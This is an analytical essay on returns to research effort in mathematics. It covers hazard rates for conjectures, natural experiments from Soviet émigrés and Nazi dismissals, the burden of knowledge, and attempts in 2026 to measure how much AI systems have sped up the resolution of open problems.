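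If people solve the easiest problems first, then each doubling of total effort yields roughly the same number of solutions, a pattern called logarithmic returns. If they work on all the problems in parallel, returns decline slightly more gently. In one of his spreadsheet examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, and everyone splits their effort equally among those still open. They solve 16 problems after 200 units of effort, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return on further effort falls by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns, because people concentrate on fewer problems as others are solved.

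Cotton-Barratt suspects that this concentration is mostly an artefact of the model. He says it might apply to something like the classification of finite simple groups, but that work in a field more often increases the number of questions than reduces it. This sensible point also weakens the case for applying logarithmic returns to mathematics as a whole. If the number of questions grows as fast as the number of mathematicians, effort per question need not grow, and output per mathematician can stay constant for the reasons given at the start.

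When effort grows exponentially, logarithmic returns produce the same number of solutions every year. This differs from a constant hazard rate. If ten problems a year are solved from a fixed list of 1,000, the hazard rate is 1 per cent at first but 2 per cent after 50 years, when 500 problems remain. The difference is small while most of the list is open.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred the same law in 1978 from the pattern of past discoveries. According to Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns*, Rescher saw first-rate discoveries accumulating linearly while resources grew exponentially, and concluded that returns must be logarithmic. This inference depends on judging correctly which discoveries are first-rate. Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the principle on nineteenth-century mathematics and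 physics. The data agreed with it except in the early phases of each discipline, when a square-root law fitted better, so that quadrupling the input doubled the return. The ratio of first-rate contributors to the logarithm of manpower also fluctuated widely.

However, when Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead, returns in nineteenth-century mathematics were constant or increasing. So whether output in that century looks stable or declining depends on whether one counts theorems or distinguished mathematicians. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. That doubt is justified, because historians may recognize only a limited number of mathematicians as great, however many deserve it.

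Kang and colleagues found no significant trend in times to proof. They infer that people have been expanding their understanding at a steady pace, which would support their finding that knowledge grows linearly. But a constant time to proof is consistent with exponential growth as well as linear growth. If the number of open problems grows by 2 per cent a year, a constant time to proof means 2 per cent more proofs every year, which is exponential growth.

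### Solutions that grow faster than conjectures

Hisano and Sornette fitted a growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year to the number of solutions and 2 per cent to the number of conjectures. If the number of mathematicians also grew by 2 per cent a year, output per mathematician rose by 1.5 per cent a year, doubling every 46 years. The hazard rate would then have risen about ninefold between 1850 and 2000, and a constant rate would describe the data poorly.

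The printed formulas look unreliable. The formula for solutions is e^(0.035 × (year − 1902)) − 6.5. It is negative before 1955, although the plotted data begin in 1850, and it gives about 40 solutions by 2012, when the list had 60. The formula for conjectures that have since been solved gives 69 stated by 2000, more than all the solved conjectures on the list. Misprints in the constants wouldn't affect the growth rates, but the curve for solutions is also a questionable fit.

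Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. With 60 solutions arriving independently, an estimated growth rate of 3.5 per cent would typically be off by about half a percentage point, and the estimate for conjectures should be more precise. The choice of period may matter more. Kang and colleagues' proofs, which come from an overlapping list, show how much:

| Period | Proofs | Proofs a year |
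|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | 23 | 0.7 |
| 1991–2004 | 24 | 1.7 |
| 2005–2021 | 14 | 0.8 |

The number of proofs a year grew by 3.7 per cent annually from the midpoint of the first period to the midpoint of the second, close to Hisano and Sornette's figure. From the midpoint of the first period to that of the last, it grew by only 0.3 per cent annually. Hisano and Sornette's growth curves end in 2000, in the middle of the burst. The later drop may partly reflect recently solved conjectures that are not yet famous. If so, the same delay also makes growth in the number of conjectures stated in recent decades look slower than it was.

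Solutions can also grow faster than conjectures simply because they come later. If a list started from nothing, the number of new conjectures grew by 2 per cent a year and the hazard rate was 1 per cent, the number solved each year would still be growing by 2.9 per cent after 50 years and 2.2 per cent after 100. Hisano and Sornette's list goes back to the seventeenth century, so this effect should have mostly faded by 2000.

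The extra growth is therefore more likely an artefact of the dates and the list than a real rise in productivity. Hisano and Sornette wrote that they would need a more realistic model of how people state conjectures before they could hope to observe such a rise. Even if solutions grew by 3.5 per cent a year, the number of publishing authors grew faster from the 1950s to the 1990s, so output per author would still have fallen by nearly 2 per cent a year.

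### Parallel or serial

Gwern took Hisano and Sornette's constant rate, and its apparent connection with population, as a hint that solving conjectures is more parallel than serial. When work is parallel, people can try different approaches at once, so adding people leads to an answer sooner. Adding people doesn't help much with serial work, because each step has to wait for the one before. On this view, conjectures stay open for a long time mainly because few people work on each one.

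The shape of the curve does rule out serial work in which every proof needs many slow steps. If every proof required ten steps in a row, each taking ten years on average, only 3 per cent of conjectures would be proved within 50 years, compared with 39 per cent at a constant rate of 1 per cent a year. But a proof may have to wait for a single idea from another field, which arrives at an unpredictable time. This would also produce a constant hazard rate, and extra people working on the conjecture itself might not make that idea arrive any sooner.

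The connection with population is even weaker evidence. Hisano and Sornette compared population with the number of conjectures people stated, not with how quickly they solved them, and two quantities that both grow exponentially will always appear related. If people work on each problem in parallel and their number grows by 2 per cent a year, the hazard rate should also grow by 2 per cent a year, as long as the problems are no harder. A constant rate supports Gwern's view only if the number of people per problem has stayed about the same, and nobody has measured that number.

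### Effort per problem

The most useful missing figure is therefore how much work has gone into each conjecture, including the ones that remain open:

| Explanation of the constant rate | Mathematicians per open problem | Years of work per resolution | Return on a year of work falls with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open stock grows with the profession | Constant | Constant | Nothing |
| Fixed list with crowding | Rising | Rising | The number of people now on the problem |
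| Fixed list of unknown difficulty | Rising | Rising | The work already done on the problem |

Crowding and unknown difficulty give the same averages, so telling them apart requires comparing individual problems. Suppose ten people are working on each of two conjectures today, one with 100 years of past work behind it and the other with 1,000. The first should be ten times as likely as the second to be settled this year if the explanation is unknown difficulty, and equally likely if it is crowding.

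A change in the number of mathematicians would not separate stable output from unknown difficulty. Suppose the profession stops growing at 1,000 members. If each still poses three problems a century and resolves one, the open stock rises from 1,000 to 2,000 in 50 years while resolutions stay at 10 a year, so the hazard rate halves to 0.5 per cent. With unknown difficulty, total past work rises from 50,000 to 100,000 years over the same period, and the hazard rate also halves. The two would agree for any other change as well, because in both cases the hazard rate is half of the year's work divided by all the work before it. The rate would stay at 1 per cent only if crowding were so severe that extra people added nothing. Separating stable output from unknown difficulty requires counting the open problems or the work on them.

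The lists that METR scored each contain a fixed set of problems, but there is no record of how many people tried to solve them. One could count the papers that mention each conjecture every year, but this would miss most failed attempts because mathematicians rarely publish them.

AI systems leave better records. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 for 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. The model solved 63 per cent of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. If the failures took as long, the total was about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result and 51 per full solution. The three-hour figure also leaves out at least one of the hardest results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function,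 which OpenAI produced by a different procedure.

A single average can't show how returns change with effort. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many of the 4,000 problems its model had solved after one hour, two hours, four hours and so on. If the Pareto rule holds and the model's hours are the right measure of effort, the model should solve about the same share of the remaining problems each time its hours double.

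## What happened when mathematicians were added or removed

We can't tell from historical trends how much one more mathematician adds, because the number of mathematicians, their tools and the problems all changed at the same time. But twice in the twentieth century, a country suddenly lost many of its mathematicians for political reasons. The Nazi government dismissed nearly a fifth of Germany's mathematics professors in 1933 and 1934, and more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed.

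Economists call such events natural experiments. They are useful when the number of researchers changes for reasons unrelated to how the research was going, and some researchers are affected much more than others. Ordinary hiring doesn't qualify, since universities tend to hire in fields that are already doing well. Suppose mathematicians in a field with many newcomers went from 1.0 papers a year to 0.9, while those in a field with no newcomers went from 1.0 to 1.1. Without newcomers, the first group would probably have risen to 1.1 too, so the estimated effect is a loss of 0.2 papers a year, twice the visible drop. This reasoning fails if the two fields would have developed differently anyway. It also misses any effect the newcomers had on both fields equally.

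### The Soviet mathematicians

Soviet mathematics developed in near isolation for decades. In 1936, a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals, and afterwards his colleagues published almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different subjects. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind.

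Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, followed 29,392 mathematicians who had worked mainly in the United States before 1990. They also identified 1,051 Soviet émigrés, 336 of whom went to the United States. From 1992 to 2008, these 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans.

For each American, Borjas and Doran measured how closely the distribution of earlier papers across 63 fields matched the Soviet distribution. They then fitted an equation of this form:

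papers in a year = person's usual output + effect of the year + effect of experience + θ × overlap (from 1992 onwards)

θ (theta) measures how much more output changed after 1992 for people with Soviet-like interests than for everyone else. With overlap measured as a correlation, θ was −0.13. This means an American whose interests matched the Soviet pattern exactly would have published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years, a third of the American average. Hardly anyone matched the pattern exactly. Among American thesis advisers the correlation averaged only 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3 per cent of the average. Borjas and Doran nevertheless describe the 2.2 papers as the average American's loss.

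The losses were much larger for some people. Among the quarter of Americans with the greatest overlap, papers in the top tenth by citations became 15 to 18 per cent rarer, depending on how overlap is measured. Complete overlap raised the chance that a mathematician would stop publishing in a given year by about half, and roughly tripled it for those in their first ten years of publishing. Younger mathematicians were about 10 percentage points more likely to leave a university that hired an émigré. Those who left such universities typically moved to institutions that published far less.

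Writing papers with émigrés seems to have protected the Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work. Those who did so published as many highly cited papers as before, but no more. However, the émigrés may have preferred to work with stronger mathematicians, who would have done well anyway. Students of émigrés published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But only about 3 per cent of students had an émigré adviser, and Borjas and Doran estimate that this gain was smaller than the losses among students of Americans with Soviet-like interests.

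### Whether total output rose

To test whether the émigrés' papers added to the total or only replaced papers by Americans, Borjas and Doran estimated how much the Americans would have published if the émigrés had not come. For the years up to 1999, they projected each American's output from its pattern before 1992. For the longer period, they used the equation above and removed the effect of overlap.

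| | Predicted without émigrés | Americans' actual output | Émigrés' output | Actual total | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year, 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | 9,246 | −236 (190) |
| Papers a year, 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 432 | 7,831 | +284 (167) |
| Citations a year, 1992–2008 | 38,194 | 36,667 | 2,945 | 39,612 | +1,418 (2,362) |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the Americans' output shrank and the émigrés filled the gap, with no evidence that total output grew much. The figures to 1999 support this fairly well, since the Americans' output was more than three standard errors below the prediction. Over the longer period it was only 149 papers a year below, less than one standard error, so total output could have grown by the full number of papers the émigrés published or not at all.

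The predictions are also less reliable than their standard errors suggest. The quarter of Americans with the least overlap, whom the émigrés should hardly have affected, published 39 per cent more than predicted from 1992 to 1999. If the method can miss by that much, a difference of 2 or 3 per cent in the total doesn't mean much. The counts also credit every co-author with a whole paper, so a paper by an American and an émigré counts twice. As Grossman's figures showed, this exaggerates growth when collaboration increases.

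The way Borjas and Doran formed the groups may explain part of the pattern. They used an index of similarity that adds up, across all fields, the shares that an American's papers and the Soviet papers have in common. No field contained much more than a tenth of Soviet papers, so an American who had worked only on partial differential equations, a popular Soviet field, would score about 0.1. Richard Bellman, one of the most prolific Americans, scored 0.41. People who publish in many fields therefore tend to score higher, and they also publish far more papers. The prediction for the most exposed quarter was 5,062 papers a year, compared with 901 for the least exposed. People selected for an unusually productive past tend to slow down afterwards, while people with few papers have more room to improve. Output could therefore have fallen in the most exposed group and risen in the least exposed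 even without any émigrés.

Borjas and Doran's index of intensity avoids this problem. It measures how large the Soviet literature was in the fields where an American published, so publishing in many fields doesn't in itself raise the score. By this index, even complete overlap reduced output by only 0.05 papers a year, which could easily be chance. The falls in citations and in highly cited papers remain large by every measure. It is therefore fairly certain that Americans with Soviet-like interests lost attention and that some lost their careers, but less certain that they wrote many fewer papers.

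### Posts, journal pages and problems

A loss of this kind could come from crowding or exhaustion. Crowding means that people compete for something in fixed supply, such as university posts or journal space. In exhaustion, the newcomers solve the good problems and leave the others with harder ones. Suppose that 300 mathematicians each prove one theorem a year and the journals have room for 200 papers. If 100 more mathematicians arrive and do the same, published papers per person fall from 0.67 to 0.5, even though each person proves as many theorems as before. If good problems run out instead, the number of theorems per person falls.

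University posts were scarce. American mathematics departments that award doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and only 6,147 in 1994–95. At the 82 leading institutions, the number fell by 127. Arthur Jaffe, then chair of mathematics at Harvard, and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American departments, and all refused. An émigré who found a research post therefore often took one that somebody else would have had. Many of those who missed out probably published less because they taught more or worked on Wall Street, which left them less time for research.

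Discovery can benefit while this happens. The mathematician Persi Diaconis told *The New York Times* in 1990 that one problem had stumped him for twenty years, although he had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Diaconis expected that they would solve it together. Reshetikhin also held a post at Harvard from 1989 to 1991. If that post would otherwise have gone to an American, a count of American papers would include the loss but might miss much of what Diaconis gained.

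Comparing countries helps to separate the two causes. If the émigrés had used up the good problems, mathematicians with similar interests should have suffered almost everywhere, because a problem solved in one country is no longer open in any other. A shortage of posts would mainly affect the countries where émigrés settled. Borjas and Doran repeated their analysis for 26 countries. Among the ten with the most mathematicians, the loss was generally larger where more émigrés had arrived relative to the mathematicians already there, after adjusting for quality. Japan received only seven émigrés and China none, and mathematicians with Soviet-like interests had no loss in either country.

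This suggests that the number of posts mattered, but the evidence covers only ten countries. Adding the other sixteen makes the estimated effect of immigration about six times smaller. Israel fits the explanation least well. It received 122 émigrés, equal to 12 per cent of its existing mathematicians, compared with 1.5 per cent in the United States. Yet its estimated loss was smaller than the American one and indistinguishable from zero. Israel may have created more posts for the émigrés, or they may have competed less directly with local mathematicians.

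By most of the measures, losses were also larger in countries whose mathematicians shared journals with foreigners. Borjas and Doran attribute this to competition for journal space. The pattern would also fit exhaustion, since people who publish in the same journals are more likely to be working on the same problems.

Evidence from economics suggests that new journals do only a little to relieve a shortage of pages. According to *Persistent Inequality in Publishing in Economics* (2026), the number of economists has grown almost sixfold since 1990, and newcomers mostly publish in lower-ranked journals. The top 1 per cent of authors received 38 per cent of the credit for papers in the five leading journals in 1990 and 78 per cent in 2025. Part of this rise is arithmetic, because the top 1 per cent now includes almost six times as many people. If the leading journals still publish only a few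 hundred authors, those authors make up a smaller share of the profession, even if the others are as able as before.

### Larger teams

The Soviet collapse brought American mathematics new ideas as well as new people. Before then, American mathematicians could read many Soviet papers in translation but rarely cited them. After 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet work roughly tripled, and Borjas and Doran estimate that the share going to older Soviet papers rose by 40 per cent.

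The economist Matt Clancy explains that the ideal way to test theories about how knowledge accumulates would be to add a large amount of new knowledge to some fields but not others, and then see how researchers responded. The opening of Soviet mathematics came close to this. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016) compared the number of authors per paper in subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong and weak. Teams grew everywhere, but more in the subfields where the Soviets had been strongest. An earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), adds that researchers in these subfields also cited more Soviet work and became more specialised. This is what one would expect if each person could master only part of the enlarged subject and needed colleagues who knew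 the rest.

Teams may also have grown because Americans worked with émigrés to help them settle in, or because fiercer competition for posts pushed people to work together. Both should have happened mainly where the émigrés lived. But Agrawal and colleagues found that teams also grew in countries outside the United States, and that this growth was unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived there. So the new knowledge seems to have affected mathematicians around the world, while the damage to careers depended at least partly on where the émigrés settled.

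Output per person can stay the same as teams grow. Two people who write two joint papers in the time each would have needed to write one alone are as productive as before. If they write only one joint paper in that time, output per author halves. Grossman's count of papers per author, with credit divided among co-authors, is stable, which fits the first case.

### The German professors

Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that about 18 per cent of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts between 1933 and 1934, including some of the most eminent. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) uses these dismissals to study how professors affect their doctoral students. This effect is normally difficult to measure because good students choose good departments. But the Nazis dismissed Jewish professors regardless of how well their students were doing, so some departments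 suddenly became much weaker while others stayed the same.

Waldinger estimated that raising a department's faculty quality by one standard deviation made its students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five in six. The students were also 16 points more likely to have their work cited at all, and they received 6.3 more citations over a lifetime. Students of highly cited professors suffered most from the dismissals. Waldinger ruled out having fewer professors per student as the only cause of the harm, according to UCLA Faculty Association's *Quality Matters* (2010), a reprinted press report.

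These effects are large, but they describe how students fared relative to each other. If Germany had a fixed number of chairs, a student who missed out on one because their adviser was dismissed left it open for someone from another university. The same is true of pages in top journals. The study therefore gives good evidence that excellent mathematicians train better mathematicians, but it can't show how much German mathematics lost as a whole. It also doesn't measure what an ordinary professor adds.

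The effect on established researchers seems to have been different. Borjas and Doran cite a later study by Waldinger, which found that the colleagues who stayed in Germany were no less productive after the best scientists left. They also cite research by Pierre Azoulay and others, which found that co-authors of star scientists became much less productive after the star died. Researchers apparently benefit from close collaborators, but not much from others in their department.

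This also means natural experiments lasting a few years will miss part of what a mathematician contributes. Suppose an excellent adviser trains ten students, and each later proves one more theorem than they would have with another adviser. Most of those ten extra theorems will appear years or decades after the students graduate, so comparing total papers just before and after the adviser arrives would miss them.

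### The burden of knowledge

Output per mathematician could decline even if there were enough posts and good problems. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2009) argues that each generation has more to learn before it can discover anything new, which he calls the knowledge burden. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower field, which means they need colleagues for any problem that extends beyond it. Jones expects the knowledge burden to slow long-run economic growth.

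If mathematicians work until 65 and reach the frontier at 30 instead of 25, they have 35 years of research instead of 40. Their lifetime output falls by an eighth if they are equally productive every year, and by more if they do their best work in their twenties. Jones's model predicts that researchers in deeper subjects will be more specialised and work in larger teams. Surprisingly, it also predicts that they will not spend longer in education, because they narrow their field instead. Jones tested the model's six predictions, including these, on data about inventors and found evidence for all of them.

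Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, studied 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in one of these journals rose significantly, as did the number of authors per article and the number of references in single-author articles. They interpret the growth of teams as a division of labour that helps researchers cope with the burden of knowledge.

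The evidence on age is more limited than the sample size suggests, because Brendel and Schweitzer had to find years of birth in public sources. Brendel's dissertation on the same question, *Die Last des Wissens* (2018), had usable ages for only 840 mathematicians. People whose year of birth is easy to find are probably better known than average. Brendel also included only those who published their first article between the ages of 25 and 45. This excludes some mistakes, but also people who started unusually early or late, which would hide part of a large change.

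Crowding could also raise the age at first publication in a leading journal. If more people compete for the same pages, newcomers will wait longer to get in, even if they reach the frontier as early as ever. Brendel found that economists' average age at their first article in a leading journal rose by about 0.10 years per year, while their average age at their first article in any economics journal rose by only about 0.055. Brendel suspects that competition and higher standards at the leading journals explain the difference. If so, they account for nearly half of the rise at leading journals. The ten mathematics journals that Brendel and Schweitzer studied are all leading ones, so their results may include a similar effect.

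Reference counts are less sensitive to competition for posts. Brendel found that the number of works cited by mathematicians who wrote their first article alone rose by about 0.28 a year, or nearly 14 between 1960 and 2009. This fits the idea that newcomers must know more than they used to, but papers may also have become easier to find, or citing them more customary. Reference counts also don't measure how much an author had to learn, since mathematicians can use a theorem without studying its proof.

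The best evidence on specialisation comes from Borjas and Doran's *The Specialization of Scientists*, which divided papers in the *Mathematical Reviews* database into the same 63 fields. Authors who began publishing in the late 1940s worked in about 3.8 of these fields over the next thirty years, while those who began in the late 1970s worked in 2.9. The average author in the earliest group took 18 years to reach a third field, compared with about 30 years for those who began between 1969 and 1980.

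People can also specialise more when the profession is larger, just as a city can support a heart surgeon and a village can't. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found that larger mathematical communities do have more specialised members. But the fivefold growth of the profession between the 1950s and the 1990s would have reduced the number of fields per person by only 0.14, about a sixth of the actual fall. The burden of knowledge may explain much of the rest.

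But the trend seems to have stopped around 1990, and even reversed slightly, although mathematicians surely didn't have less to learn. Borjas and Doran suggest that collaboration made it easier to enter new fields, since mathematicians were more likely to be writing in a field new to them when a paper had more authors. If this is right, having more to learn did make changing fields harder, but collaboration offset the difficulty.

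Some critics doubt that the burden has to grow. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that researchers don't need to learn all past knowledge to create something new, and gives the replacement of Greek geometric algebra by symbolic equations as an example. This is a good point about mathematics, since a student can now learn about groups without reading Lagrange's long memoir on equations. Discussion of the post also raises the possibility that researchers are older simply because populations have aged. That could raise the average age of all authors, but it is less likely to explain why newcomers are older when they first publish. Eric Gilliam, who writes the newsletter FreakTakes, considers the hypothesis flimsy in light of history, but he describes it as the claim that ideas become much harder to find as knowledge grows. That claim is broader than Jones's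 argument about what researchers have to learn.

### What one more mathematician adds

Dividing the changes in total output by the 336 émigrés gives a rough estimate of how much each one added to American mathematics. From 1992 to 1999, the total fell by 0.7 papers a year per émigré, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.4. The émigrés themselves published 1.1 papers a year each, so their papers clearly did not all add to the total. Over the longer period, the estimate is a gain of 0.8, with a range from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 1.8.

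The range from the longer-term data is wide enough to fit all three models of marginal output. If extra mathematicians added nothing, the gain would be zero. If they didn't reduce anyone else's output, it would be 1.3 papers a year, which is what the émigrés themselves published over the longer period. Under the square-root rule, in which doubling the number of mathematicians raises output by 41 per cent, it would be about 0.65.

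The émigrés also weren't typical. They published about four times as much as the average American. Among Americans who published at all between 1978 and 2008, the most common total was one paper. Average mathematicians would probably have added less than the émigrés did, even if there had been a post for each. The German evidence is consistent with this, because students of highly cited professors lost the most when their advisers left.

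An extra mathematician who brings new methods, trains students and has a newly created post is therefore likely to add far more than one who competes for an existing post in a crowded field. But all these studies measured papers, citations and careers rather than resolved problems. A better test of whether the Soviet mathematicians increased the rate of discovery would take lists of problems that were open in 1990, in fields such as integral equations and statistics, and compare how many were resolved over the next twenty years. If the newcomers increased discovery, problems should have been resolved faster in the fields where the Soviets were strong, whereas the rate should have changed little if they only took other people's posts.

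## Measuring discovery by AI systems in 2026

On 2 December 2026, djbinder wrote that AI systems had recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. He wrote that AI systems and people relying heavily on them had solved dozens in a few months. That count is, if anything, too low, since OpenAI's release of 6 October alone contained about 234 full solutions. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, mathematicians would need a stock of about 23,400 open problems to solve that many in a year.

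djbinder compares mathematicians to professional Go players after the program AlphaGo, but points out that Go players can keep competing with each other, whereas a theorem stays proved. Each AI solution therefore also removes a problem from the open stock that people work on. To work out how much faster discovery has become, one would need to know how many problems the systems tried, what the attempts cost, and how many of the same problems people would have solved anyway.

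### Papers, Erdős problems and algorithms

In its August survey, METR looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in every series of discoveries it could find. New arXiv papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite sets, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. At arXiv's earlier growth rates, doubling would have taken about a decade.

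This count of papers has the usual faults of such counts. Litt (2026) shows the same surge in *The End of Mathematics* and finds it unclear how interesting or correct the extra papers are. Computer security offers a useful comparison because some projects grade the severity of reported vulnerabilities. METR found that reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Across the projects that grade severity, reports of more serious vulnerabilities generally grew more slowly than reports of less serious ones. Important theorems may well be increasing more slowly than minor ones, too.

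Paul Erdős's problems make a better series because each has a definite answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Thomas Bloom's website listed 565 as solved and 652 as open in August. In METR's series, which dates solutions only roughly, the number of solutions rose in 2024 and again in 2026, and a great many of the 2026 solutions were credited to AI. METR had no good explanation for the 2024 rise.

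Drawing attention to neglected problems can apparently raise their chance of being solved in a given year, even if mathematicians' ability doesn't change. Bloom's website of Erdős problems may well have done this. He launched it in 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, he changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, which is about 67 a year, or a tenth of the number now open. Most of these changes came before AI systems could solve such problems by themselves. However, some of the solutions were years old, and many Erdős problems are easy.

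METR saw no clear acceleration in any of seven series on algorithms, including the exponent for matrix multiplication. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI's model reduced the number of steps needed to multiply two n-digit numbers from about n log n to about n (log n)^0.9999999999999. Ignoring constant factors, this saves less than one part in a trillion for numbers with a billion digits. The result would barely change a graph of running times, but it would be a major event in a count of barriers broken, because this barrier had stood since the 1960s.

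### The lists in December

When METR surveyed the fixed lists of problems, AI systems had helped with only three entries: the Jacobian conjecture on Smale's list, Problem 44 on Green's, and half of Green's Problem 100. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. Since then, AI systems have settled two of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he found with the company's Claude models. The announcement was four pages long (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). The formal proof took 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

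| List | Open at the start of 2026 | Resolved in 2026 | Share resolved | Average yearly rate before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | 16 | 1 | 6% | 0.4% |
| Smale | 14 | 3 | 21% | 0.9% |
| Millennium Prize | 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.6% |
| Green (to August) | 88 | 2½ | 3% | 2.0% |
| Open Problems Project (to August) | 61 | 0 | 0% | 0.4% |

These are minimum figures, since the October release may contain answers to other problems on the lists. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the Millennium results. If each of the six problems had a 1 per cent chance of being solved in 2026, the probability of two or more solutions was about 1 in 700. The three solutions on Green's list could more easily be due to chance. Mathematicians had been solving just under two of its problems a year, and at that pace the probability of three or more solutions within eight months is about 1 in 8. The mathematicians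 Ma, Tang and Xu solved one of the three, Problem 90, and METR does not count it among the AI results.

The rows also overlap. The Riemann hypothesis is on three of the lists and the Navier–Stokes problem on two, so the six resolutions in the first three rows are only three discoveries. Famous problems also now attract effort in a way they did not before. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from 10,000 AI agents working together and cost millions of dollars in computing, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), which quotes *Scientific American*. Nobody has spent that much on an average problem in computational geometry. The share of Millennium problems resolved each year rose from an average of 0.6 per cent to 33 per cent partly because these are the problems companies most want to solve.

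### What controlled evidence requires

In a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao complained that most evidence about AI and research mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists his four objections: companies announce successes but not failures; they often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used; it is unclear how much mathematicians guided the system; and it is unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature. The paper adds that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

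The Erdős problems provide examples of most of these. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed to be the first solution of an Erdős problem by a language model alone. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had published an answer in 1977. Quanta Magazine also reports that Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was open, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. Such results depend partly on skill at prompting, which is not a mathematical skill.

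OpenAI's announcement of 1 August presented ten results by an early version of its Astra model but left out the failures, so the model's success rate is unknown. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success, but not how many, and that it had not spent much on each, according to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures OpenAI tried. The cost is also unclear. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's statement that the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000, which sounds like a total, but Willison (2026) takes it to be the cost per problem.

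If the success rate was 1 to 5 per cent, OpenAI tried between 200 and 1,000 problems. Assuming that each failure cost as much as each success, the cost per solution could range from $4,000 (if $2,000 was the total for the ten solved problems and the success rate was 5 per cent) to $200,000 (if $2,000 was the cost per problem and the success rate was 1 per cent). The announcement is compatible with both figures, so it is nearly useless for estimating returns to effort.

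### Sets with a known number of failures

For a few efforts, we know how many problems the AI attempted. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 Erdős problems marked as open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others, so more than two thirds of the problems that could then be marked as solved were not new discoveries. In May another DeepMind team's agent resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom found that several statements could belong to the same problem, and that the nine came from seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four.

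Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős to meet Tao's objections. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open Erdős problems, looking for those that seemed most difficult and interesting. He required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no human help, and it must write a proof or disproof in Lean. Epoch AI publishes the code and reports the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, of the five models run for the launch, GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other four resolved none.

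The last column of the table converts each result into the number of years mathematicians would need to resolve the same share of problems at a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year.

| Problems | Tried | Resolved | Share | Years at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems, DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| Formal Erdős statements, DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra, at launch | 68 | 2 | 2.9% | 3.0 |
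| OpenAI's October release, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 5.9% | 6.0 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, anyone, by 29 October | 68 | 17 | 25% | 29 |

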